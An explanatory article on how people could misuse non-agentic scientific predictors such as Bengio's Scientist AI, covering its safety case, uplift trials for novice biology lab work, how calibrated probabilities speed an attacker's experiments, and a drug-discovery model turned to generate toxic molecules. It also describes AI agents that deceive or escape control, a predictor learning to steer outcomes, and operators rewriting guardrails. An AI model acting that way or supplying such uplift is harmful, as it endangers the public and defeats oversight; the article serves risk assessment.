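# Misuse and weaponization of powerful non-agentic scientific predictors

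## What a non-agentic scientific predictor is and what its safety case leaves out

A non-agentic scientific predictor is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers questions about the world with probabilities and explanations but, however much it knows, has no goals of its own and no means of acting on the world itself. A doctor might ask it how likely a drug is to work against a lung disease and get back a probability and the reasons for it. An AI agent, by contrast, plans and carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running code or sending messages.

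Earlier writers on AI safety discussed similar machines as "oracles", usually imagining a superintelligence that engineers would confine and question. The best-known design today is Scientist AI, by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and his colleagues. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that AI companies were racing to build general-purpose agents that might deceive people or escape their control, and that a system built to understand the world could deliver many of the same benefits with far less risk. They proposed using it to speed up the work of human scientists, to check the actions AI agents propose and block harmful ones, and to help researchers build still smarter AI more safely. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

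The safety case for non-agentic predictors mainly addresses the worry that an AI system could have aims nobody intended. A system without aims would still hold a great deal of knowledge, and the people questioning it would have their own aims.

### Three ingredients of agency

*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview that Fornasiere, Richardson, Bengio and colleagues wrote for LawZero, breaks agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess engine has it because it favours winning over losing. A classifier trained only to match its data lacks it, but doubling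 the weight on one category gives the classifier a preference that did not come from the data.

Scientist AI aims for as much intelligence as possible while limiting goal-directedness and affordances, the system's means of acting. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of these three properties substantially reduces the risk, because a highly intelligent system with strong goals cannot affect the world if it has no way to act, and one with every means of acting but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction.

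That reasoning covers a predictor operating on its own. A person who consults it already has goals, and may have a laboratory or money to pursue them, so the two together can have all three ingredients even if the predictor has only one. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge a similar point about existing language models. They write that a model that only predicts text has no goals relative to its training data, but that the code around it, or further training, can easily give it some.

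### Predictor, Explainer and scaffold

The design took its current form in mid-2026, when *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out a formal argument for its safety. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05. A language model also produces probabilities, but they measure how likely one word is to follow others in human writing, not how likely a claim is to be true.

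To train the Predictor for truth, its developers first sort the data, a step they call contextualization. They record direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a statement that a particular source made at a particular time. If the internet filled up with pages claiming the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas the Predictor would gain evidence only about the people making it. The Predictor would still have to assign a probability to the claim being true.

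The predictor should assign the Bayesian posterior, which is a starting probability updated on the evidence. Say a gardener finds yellowing leaves on a plant. In her experience, 30% of such plants lack iron and the other 70% stand in waterlogged soil. She then notices that the veins are still green. Suppose this happens in 80% of the plants that lack iron and 10% of the waterlogged ones. Out of 1,000 yellowing plants, green veins would appear on 240 that lack iron and 70 that are waterlogged. The probability that her plant lacks iron therefore rises from 30% to 240 out of 310, or about 77%.

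Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that about 77% of the plants to which she gives 77% turn out to lack iron. She could calculate her figure correctly and still be wrong, for example if her starting 30% came from a region with different soil. Bengio and colleagues' definition of an honest Predictor allows for such mistakes. It requires the Predictor to be calibrated and non-strategic, with outputs that depend only on the starting assumptions, the type of model and the data.

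Training has to bring the network close to that posterior without teaching it to steer events. LawZero describes a Brazilian footballer who could make his World Cup forecast accurate by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. Training could reward the same trick if it scored the Predictor on how events turned out after people had read its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that no training signal depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers, a property they call consequence-invariance. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of an action, including the effects of publishing its own forecast, but training never rewards it for causing one effect rather than another.

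For hard questions there is a second component, the Explainer, which generates candidate reasons. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture holds, the Explainer might produce the sketch of a proof. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to the statements in the sketch, and the system can average over several such sketches before it returns a number. It can also display the sketch as an explanation. The Explainer does not need to be neutral, Fornasiere and colleagues argue, because the Predictor evaluates whatever it generates. (They call the two components the estimator and the generator.)

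The scaffold is ordinary code around both that sends queries to the Predictor and decides what to release. One part of it, the guardrail, withholds an answer when the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of some designated harm by too much.

### What the safety case covers

Such a system could lead to harm through honest error, misalignment or misuse. If the Predictor gives a valley a 5% chance of flooding because the river data are sparse, and the valley floods, that is honest error. If it gives 5% because training left it with a tendency to tell officials what they want to hear, that is misalignment, which Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes as AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with the system, as when a burglar uses an accurate flood forecast to work out which houses will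 be empty.

Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that when a malicious user extracts dangerous knowledge from a current model despite its safety training, misalignment may be part of the reason. But either danger can exist without the other. In *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, CBS News asked Bengio about his turn to safety research. He said that intelligence can serve very bad ends, which may be those of a system's users or of the system itself.

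The formal argument of 2026 is about the AI itself. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, deploying it would raise the odds of a harm that the designers have specified by more than a set limit. They then bound the probability that training produces one:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors that fit the data about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The theorem follows by simple algebra if C is assumed to be finite, and the harder part is arguing that R and C are both small. The argument for C is that training contains no signal pointing towards harmful outcomes, so it does not directly favor dangerous Predictors.

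For R, the argument is that serious harm would take a long run of safety estimates that were all wrong in the same direction. Their example is a Predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to pass 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 errors in total. If each error had a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring and the errors were independent, the chance of all of them occurring would be 1 in 10^20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and they give the figure only for a sense of scale. They also concede that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and that testing could show that R is too large but could not by itself certify that it is small. The result therefore depends on plausible conjectures that nobody has yet checked on a trained system.

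Counting errors this way does not address misuse. The burglar needs no errors, let alone 10,000 coordinated ones, and a more accurate Predictor helps him more. The argument relies on the guardrail to stop him, and it further assumes that even a perfectly honest Predictor running behind the guardrail would keep the total added risk under the limit. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume this for each harm and each deployment, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk.

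The scope section of the safety case for the Scientist AI (SAI) Predictor explicitly excludes "misuse by humans who intentionally deploy an honest SAI Predictor in harmful ways" and honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also excludes queries that attackers craft to defeat the system, deployments in which several Predictors interact, and cases where somebody engineers the starting assumptions or the data so that even the correct posterior steers towards harm.

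The safety case also doesn't cover agents that developers might build on top of the Predictor. The abstract ends by noting that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats the main exclusions and adds that LawZero is now researching agentic extensions.

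In its plain-language account of the design, LawZero writes that the training yields "neither sycophant nor schemer, but it does not thereby produce a saint". A sycophant here is a system that flatters its users, and a schemer is one that pursues hidden goals. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but that principle does not constrain its answers. LawZero considers this a strength because it keeps the answers accurate. It also means that the Predictor itself won't refuse a request made for a harmful purpose, so any refusal has to come from the scaffold or from the people who decide who gets access.

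### How far the project has got

Scientist AI is still mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm, and they leave empirical tests of their main assumptions to future work. In their design, the Predictor is trained from scratch on contextualized data, though they suggest that a version adapted from an existing language model could provide early evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is underway and that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scale.

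LawZero's funding and computing power have grown quickly. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. That September the governments of Canada and Germany committed C$300 million, splitting the cost between them (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The money will help pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

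As of November 2026, LawZero had not yet demonstrated a working product. It planned to show its first products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and the system would first monitor other companies' AI models and block actions it rated too risky. Claims about what people could do with a mature Scientist AI are therefore forecasts, and they must be based on the published design and existing AI systems.

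### User, operator and custodian

How much a person could do with a scientific predictor depends on how much of the system they control. A user can only ask it questions through an interface that others control. An operator runs the system and controls its scaffold. A custodian is the institution that holds the model and decides who may use it and for what. One organization can fill more than one role, and LawZero would presumably be both operator and custodian of the first Predictor it trains.

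The safeguards LawZero has described mainly restrict the user. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse Scientist AI and that access will need restriction and regulation, but they are optimistic about a public interface and think two rules may be enough to make it safe. Users could ask only for facts, and could not ask how an agent, such as an expert chemist, would behave. A second copy of the system would filter out forbidden questions and any others whose answers were likely to cause significant harm.

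A user has to find a way around such rules, but an operator can rewrite them because they are part of the scaffold. An operator can also connect the Predictor to other software that acts on its answers. The custodian chooses the operators and sets the terms on which they work. The 2026 paper has no equivalent role. Its theorem takes the guardrail and the list of harms as given and does not address who wrote them.

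## What it means for answers alone to help someone build a weapon

A burglar who asks an AI system which houses will be empty during a flood gains nothing if the newspaper printed the same forecast that morning. Researchers therefore judge how dangerous an AI system's answers are by uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success at a task when they have the system, compared with the best tools they would have without it:

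uplift = P(success with the AI) − P(success with the best alternative)

The second term changes over time. In 2023 the best alternative to a new AI system was usually a search engine. A scientific predictor released in 2027 would provide uplift only if it added something to the language models that anyone can already use and to a large stock of specialized software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey of AI tools for biology in which 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Against that baseline, even a very capable predictor might show little uplift. But a series of releases can each add little to the one before and still add a lot in total.

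### Relative and absolute uplift

Suppose an AI system raises an amateur's chance of building a working clock from raw metal from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a trained clockmaker's chance from 20% to 30%. The amateur gains more in relative terms, because their chance triples while the clockmaker's grows by half, but the clockmaker gains 10 percentage points and the amateur gains 0.2.

Which gain matters more depends on how many people in each group try. If 10,000 amateurs and 50 clockmakers tried, the system would lead to about 20 extra clocks from the amateurs and 5 from the clockmakers. Nobody has good figures for how many people would attempt a weapon, and a skilled team could presumably build a more harmful one.

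Chan and her co-authors compare what different users gain. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but they still lack skill at the bench. Organized groups can do more with the same answers because they can pool skills and equipment. People with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they ask sharper questions and can spot bad replies, while experts mostly gain speed and breadth in their own field. States may gain little relative to their high baseline, but a modest improvement could mean more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced laboratories.

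Most of the public argument concerns novices. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, observes that people who want to commit such attacks rarely have the expertise and resources to do it. The fear is that AI could supply the missing expertise. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also quoted there, shares this worry about novices but adds that people who already have expertise might be able to cause destruction on a larger scale.

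### Harm from true answers

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread or possible spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. An honest and accurate predictor would be a much greater source of such hazards than a chatbot that often makes up its chemistry.

*Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories, lists several ways the harm can arise. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the combination of a safe. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without details, such as that safes of a certain make open if someone chills the lock. An attention hazard arises when someone points to knowledge that is already public, such as by mentioning that the museum has a safe of that make.

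A predictor that returns only probabilities could help someone build a weapon. If a person already has a list of rough ideas, learning that one has a 90% chance of working and each of the others 2% would be enough, without any written instructions.

### The tacit-knowledge objection

The main objection is that building a weapon takes more than information. Someone has to obtain materials, equip a workplace, keep an organization together and do delicate work by hand. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

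Suppose a project has five stages, all of which have to succeed, and a beginner has a 50% chance at each. If the stages are independent, the whole project has about a 3% chance of success. If perfect answers made three of the stages certain but didn't help with the other two, which depend on the beginner's manual skill, the chance would rise to 25%.

If the two manual stages each had only a 5% chance of success, the same perfect answers would raise the total chance from about 0.03% to 0.25%. The relative uplift is eightfold either way, but the absolute uplift is 22 percentage points in the earlier case and about 0.2 in this one. The disagreement is therefore largely about how hard the manual stages are and whether good answers can make them easier too.

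Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, think people overrate the manual barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that people could write down but usually haven't. Somatic knowledge is muscle memory. Communal knowledge exists only in a group whose members coordinate their expertise. A predictor could plausibly supply much of the weak kind but very little of the somatic kind.

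Jia and colleagues rank skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, and that learning to follow a procedure reliably takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years, by their estimate, and they accept that this kind of expert judgment is a real barrier for novices. But they argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. As evidence that these are within reach, they note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that about 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering biology each year.

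These figures are weak evidence about what a person working alone could do. The graduates and competitors generally had teachers and working laboratories, and many took years. A fairer test would give beginners a laboratory but no teacher, and check whether an AI system could make up for the lack of one.

### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested how much language models help novices do biology lab work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks they worked on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants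 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial measured how much the answers helped, not how well the safeguards worked.

This study is the closest available evidence on how much a scientific predictor would help its user, since the models only answered questions and the participants did all the work. Four participants with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence, which consisted of three of the five tasks. The ratio was 0.79, but with so few finishers the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. On the task of keeping cells alive through several rounds of growth, 68.8% of those with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference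 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, after they had seen how few people finished. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further through the work at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio was 1.32. Since 6.6% of people finished that sequence without AI, this ratio would mean roughly 2 extra finishers in every 100 people, and the top of its interval, 2.35, would mean about 9.

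Active Site explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the end result is noisy because only about 6% of people finished all three core tasks. The chance of finishing all three is the product of the chances of finishing each, and with so few successes, one or two lucky participants in a group of 76 can swing the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It does rule out the very large effects that some people feared from models of that time. Experts and practiced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. One of the people who ran the trial, writing for the evaluation organization METR (2026), reports that several of these experts and forecasters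 somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk afterwards.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which made the trial easier than real life because they did not have to obtain either. But they could work on the tasks only during four-hour sessions and could not study at home, which made it harder. Many may also have been poor at using the models. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to show what has gone wrong, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

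### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis of the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, suggests that the models caused a good part of the failure. It looked at the task on which participants had to pick the right components from a stock list and join them. In the original coding, 56 of the 77 people with AI had requested the right components but only 12 of those finished, which made it look as though a lack of hands-on skill had stopped the other 44.

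The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right components with a suitable method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished. The others had gone wrong on decisions that a person could make entirely at a computer, and the language models had often given bad advice about them.

If all 60 people who requested any materials had received correct advice and then done as well as those 29, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who made the right choice despite bad advice may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues say they can't tell whether the others would have failed anyway.

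Still, for a scientific predictor, the reanalysis may matter more than the trial's main result. The need for hands-on skill, which Imperiale points out, and the bad advice found in the transcripts are separate limits, and better AI removes only the second. A predictor built for accuracy would directly reduce bad advice, and one with calibrated probabilities could also warn users which answers not to trust. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and expect that future trials could find greater uplift. No laboratory trial of comparable size has yet tested that expectation.

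### Tests on paper and at the computer

Tests that leave out the laboratory show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems that could matter for both medicine and misuse, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had access to several leading models, and others had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures appear to be odds ratios. The accuracies themselves differ by a factor of about 3.5.

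AI did not help on one of the researchers' eight problem sets, a long virology exercise on which novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that the exercise was based on, and they suspect that participants therefore only had to read the right source, not find it. If they are right, much of what the models contributed on the other sets was finding and combining published knowledge. Skeptics have long argued that a language model adds nothing to a search engine because the facts are already online. Jasper Götting of SecureBio replies in the Transformer article that having the information synthesized in response to one question is starkly different from trying, probably without success, to find the pieces.

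The best-known measure of practical knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio with other institutions. Each of its 322 questions describes a failed experiment and asks for the likely cause. The developers wanted questions that nobody could answer with a search engine, and some depend on images or on advice colleagues share by word of mouth. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that when the test appeared in April 2025, virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. By 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, which Hindustan Times puts on a par with teams of leading virologists.

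Experts do badly because of the scoring. Each question offers four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one. Random guessing on a question with four statements would succeed about one time in sixteen. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices without AI scored 5.1%, no better than that, while novices with AI scored 27.7% and experts scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices. Models working alone usually did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered the scores.

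The table sets these results beside those from the laboratory.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Absolute difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core laboratory sequence, Hong and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1 point | 0.8 |
| Growing cells, Hong and colleagues | 68.8% | 55.3% | +14 points | 1.2 |
| All computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues | over 17% | about 5% | +12 points | about 3.4 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues | 27.7% | 5.1% | +23 points | 5.4 |

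The two sets of numbers measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean either is wrong. A question test shows what a system knows, but not whether a beginner would think to ask the question, understand the reply or carry it out.

The Virology Capabilities Test, however, is unusually close to what the Predictor in Scientist AI would do, since both tasks are essentially judging whether statements are true. A Predictor that worked as its designers hope should do very well on the test. Restricting public users to questions of fact would not exclude questions like these, because they are all questions of fact, so the filter that screens for harm would have to block them.

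Scores also depend on the version of the test. Beam's developers used only the 107 questions that need no images, out of 279 in their version (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). They caution that scores on this subset do not represent the whole test, which itself leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

### How developers decide what counts as dangerous

AI companies set capability thresholds at which they add stronger safeguards, without waiting for proof of uplift, and in 2025 they began to act on these thresholds for biology. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is a weaker claim than that the models do help, and it is consistent with the null result from the laboratory.

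Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, partly because of the uplift shown in its own trials, according to Zhang and colleagues. In those trials, novices worked with its models over a sustained period. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists the uplift as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It also lists an Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift. Earlier studies that compared language models against web access on planning tasks had also found little. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 participants showed at most a mild improvement that could have been chance. A RAND exercise in which teams drew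 up attack plans found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI.

Question tests made these decisions easy while models did worse than experts, because a company could use a low score to help rule out serious uplift. A high score does not show that a model provides serious uplift, so the tests stopped giving a clear answer once models overtook the experts. The post for METR argues that trials with real people are now needed, and proposes running them about twice a year, separately from the launch of any one model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way.

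Trials would also have to include people other than novices. Active Site's trial directly tests only whether AI lets beginners do laboratory work they could not do otherwise. A trial of whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder to run, because there are fewer experts to recruit, there is no established procedure to score them against, and the research itself is more dangerous. The METR post urges researchers to start piloting such studies now.

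This gap is particularly awkward for a scientific predictor because experts may be the users it helps most, since they are better placed than novices to ask precise questions and recognize a useful probability. METR's proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial shows the need, and METR concedes in the post that this assumption fails for any release that nobody can take back.

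## What calibrated theories and stated uncertainty add for an attacker

Researchers repeatedly decide what to try, what to test next and when to stop testing. These decisions are much the same whether the goal is a vaccine or a weapon, so the qualities that would make a scientific predictor useful to honest researchers would also make it useful to an attacker.

One of those qualities is good explanations. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expected Scientist AI's theories to be short, readable causal explanations, because the design favors compact theories that predict well. Users could keep asking for more detail about any part of a theory. Suppose a hobbyist notices that the salt crystals she grows in the cellar are clearer than the ones she grows upstairs. From that pattern alone, she knows to use the cellar. If she also learns that temperature swings make her crystals cloudy,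 she can grow clear ones anywhere by insulating the jar, but she can also spoil someone else's by varying the temperature.

### Fewer failed trials

Say the grower wants to make a new kind of crystal and has 20 recipes, exactly one of which works. If she tries them in random order, the right one is equally likely to come up anywhere from 1st to 20th, so she needs 10.5 trials on average. Now suppose a calibrated predictor gives 40%, 20% and 10% to three of the recipes and spreads the remaining 30% evenly over the other 17. If she starts with the likeliest, the average falls to:

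0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.7

The 12 is the average position of the other 17 recipes, which she would try 4th to 20th. She saves more than half the work even though the recipe the predictor ranks first is more likely to fail than to succeed. If she can make only three attempts, her chance of success rises from 15% to 70%.

The order of the recipes alone would produce that saving, but she needs calibrated probabilities to plan. An overconfident system might rank the recipes in the same order but give the top one a 95% chance of working. She would then buy material for only one attempt, and 60% of the time she would end up with nothing.

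In *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, Zhiyuan Zhang (2026) found a similar saving by replaying public measurements from microfluidics, the handling of tiny amounts of liquid in narrow channels. On 301 hard cases, a search guided by a trained model needed an average of 5.72 measurements to get within 3% of the target, while random proposals needed 11.35. Zhang used only existing data and claims no laboratory validation.

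### The most informative next experiment

Sometimes it is better to find out why trials fail than to try the next most promising recipe. Suppose the grower's crystals keep coming out cloudy, and she thinks dust in the solution and swings in temperature are equally likely causes. She filters the solution and changes nothing else. The next crystal has a 90% chance of being clear if dust is the cause, and a 90% chance of being cloudy if temperature is. A clear crystal would therefore raise the probability of dust from 50% to 90%, and a cloudy one would do the same for temperature.

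Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. For two theories with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a choice between two hypotheses is 1 bit at 50–50 and about 0.47 bits at 90–10, so a test that is right 90% of the time yields about 0.53 bits of information when the hypotheses start out equally likely. A test that is right only 60% of the time yields about 0.03 bits, roughly an eighteenth as much.

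The test most likely to produce a good crystal may not be the most informative one. If she both filtered the solution and insulated the jar, she would probably get a clear crystal under either theory and learn nothing about the cause. That would be fine if she wanted one crystal, but to grow hundreds, or much bigger ones, she would do better to find the cause first.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses this trade-off as a formula for automated laboratories. The framework picks the experiment with the highest value of:

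expected usefulness + η × information gain − λ × cost − κ × risk

The Greek letters are weights. The people running the laboratory choose them and decide what counts as useful. Someone who did not care about endangering others could set κ to zero, and the rest of the formula would work just as well.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed giving Scientist AI an experiment generator based on information gain. Nobody could list every possible experiment, so they would train a neural network to sample more informative experiments more often. They planned to use GFlowNets, a method of training a network to produce varied candidates in proportion to a score.

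Computing each experiment's exact score would take a lot of computation, because it means averaging over many theories and possible outcomes. Developers would therefore train a second network to estimate the score from synthetic examples. For each example, the system samples an experiment, then a relevant theory that it rates as plausible, and then an outcome possible under that theory. Humans would perform or simulate the experiments proposed by the trained experiment generator and add the results to the data.

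The proposal makes a fairly good case that science does not need an AI agent. But information gain does not depend on why someone wants the information. An experiment that reveals what makes a crystal shatter gets the same score whether the grower wants to prevent shattering or cause it.

Bengio and colleagues recognize the danger and say that Scientist AI should also act as a guardrail on the generator "to avoid sampling dangerous or unethical experiments". An experiment can be safe to run and still produce knowledge that helps someone do harm, so the guardrail would have to both assess the procedure and estimate what people might do with the result.

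Another suggested precaution for experiment design is to rule out plans in which the AI tampers with the source of its own information. This protects against a misaligned system, but not against a user who wants accurate results for a bad purpose.

### Trusting a result without a test

A calibrated probability can also make a test unnecessary. Suppose the grower is making a large crystal as a surprise for her sister, who shares the kitchen. She can test small crystals in a cupboard, but a full-size rehearsal would fill the kitchen for two weeks and give the surprise away. If the predictor gives a 95% chance that the small-scale recipe will work at full size, she can skip the rehearsal and grow the crystal once, while her sister is on holiday. If it gives 55%, she has to rehearse or risk having no present.

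Calibrated predictions would give an attacker a stronger reason to skip tests. Tests take space, materials and often other people, so neighbors, suppliers or the police might notice them. A prediction that replaced a test would save time and remove an opportunity to catch the attacker.

This works only if high probabilities are trustworthy, which the Scientist AI design aims to ensure. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that, with enough computing power, the Predictor will almost never be highly confident when the evidence does not justify it. This is meant to protect users from confident falsehoods, but it would protect dishonest users too.

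Researchers already use stated uncertainty to spend less on tests. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) describes a system for automated laboratories that predicts the result of an expensive, detailed measurement from a cheap, coarse one, and chooses which measurement to make based on how uncertain its prediction is. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026), specialized biology models increasingly predict outcomes that researchers could once learn only from animal experiments.

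However, Zhang found no statistic that could certify an individual candidate without new measurements of it. Even a perfect Bayesian calculation only reflects the available data, so when nobody has measured anything similar, a well-calibrated predictor should return an answer close to its starting assumptions. Prediction could therefore replace tests more often for variations on well-studied things than for anything really new. Even with perfect calibration, about one in 20 candidates given a 95% chance of working will fail.

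### A drug-discovery model pointed the other way

The best-known case of someone redirecting a narrow scientific model comes from drug discovery. The organizers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on how new science affects arms control, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for drugs for rare diseases, to speak about how AI drug-discovery software might be misused. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, then had their software search for toxic molecules. They normally used toxicity data to steer it away from dangerous ones.

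The software produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on an ordinary computer. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, a good number of which it predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. The result disturbed Ekins and Urbina, so they did not narrow the list further, and they did not make or test any of the molecules. They published an account in 2022 as a warning.

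The software had no goals of its own in any interesting sense and could only propose molecules, but people could still turn it from medicine to weapons with very little effort. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software. It did not show that the molecules were toxic, because nobody had made them.

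Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programs had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment as a wake-up call but point out that anyone set on making chemical weapons would find established methods easier than new ones. They work at the Swiss laboratory that helps organize the conference, and one of them, Cédric Invernizzi, also co-wrote the 2022 account.

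Ekins and Urbina had to change what their software searched for, whereas a user of the Predictor would only have to ask how toxic a compound is. A chemist screening out toxic compounds and a poisoner looking for them need the same information, and an honest Predictor without a guardrail would give both the same estimate.

The predictor could also help pick out the few of the 40,000 molecules worth making and testing, which Ekins and Urbina did not do. A system that did this reliably would be much harder to build, because its probabilities would need support from real measurements.

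### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Research laboratories now combine prediction with physical trials. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which automated equipment runs experiments and algorithms use the results to choose the next ones. It lists uses in fields including chemistry, materials and protein engineering.

One of these laboratories, PoLARIS, built by researchers at North Carolina State and Brown universities, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanocrystals brighter. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* ("When the laboratory chooses its next experiment"), the researchers chose the ingredients and the property to improve. The platform then varied proportions, temperature and reaction time, measured each product and used the result to adjust the next recipe.

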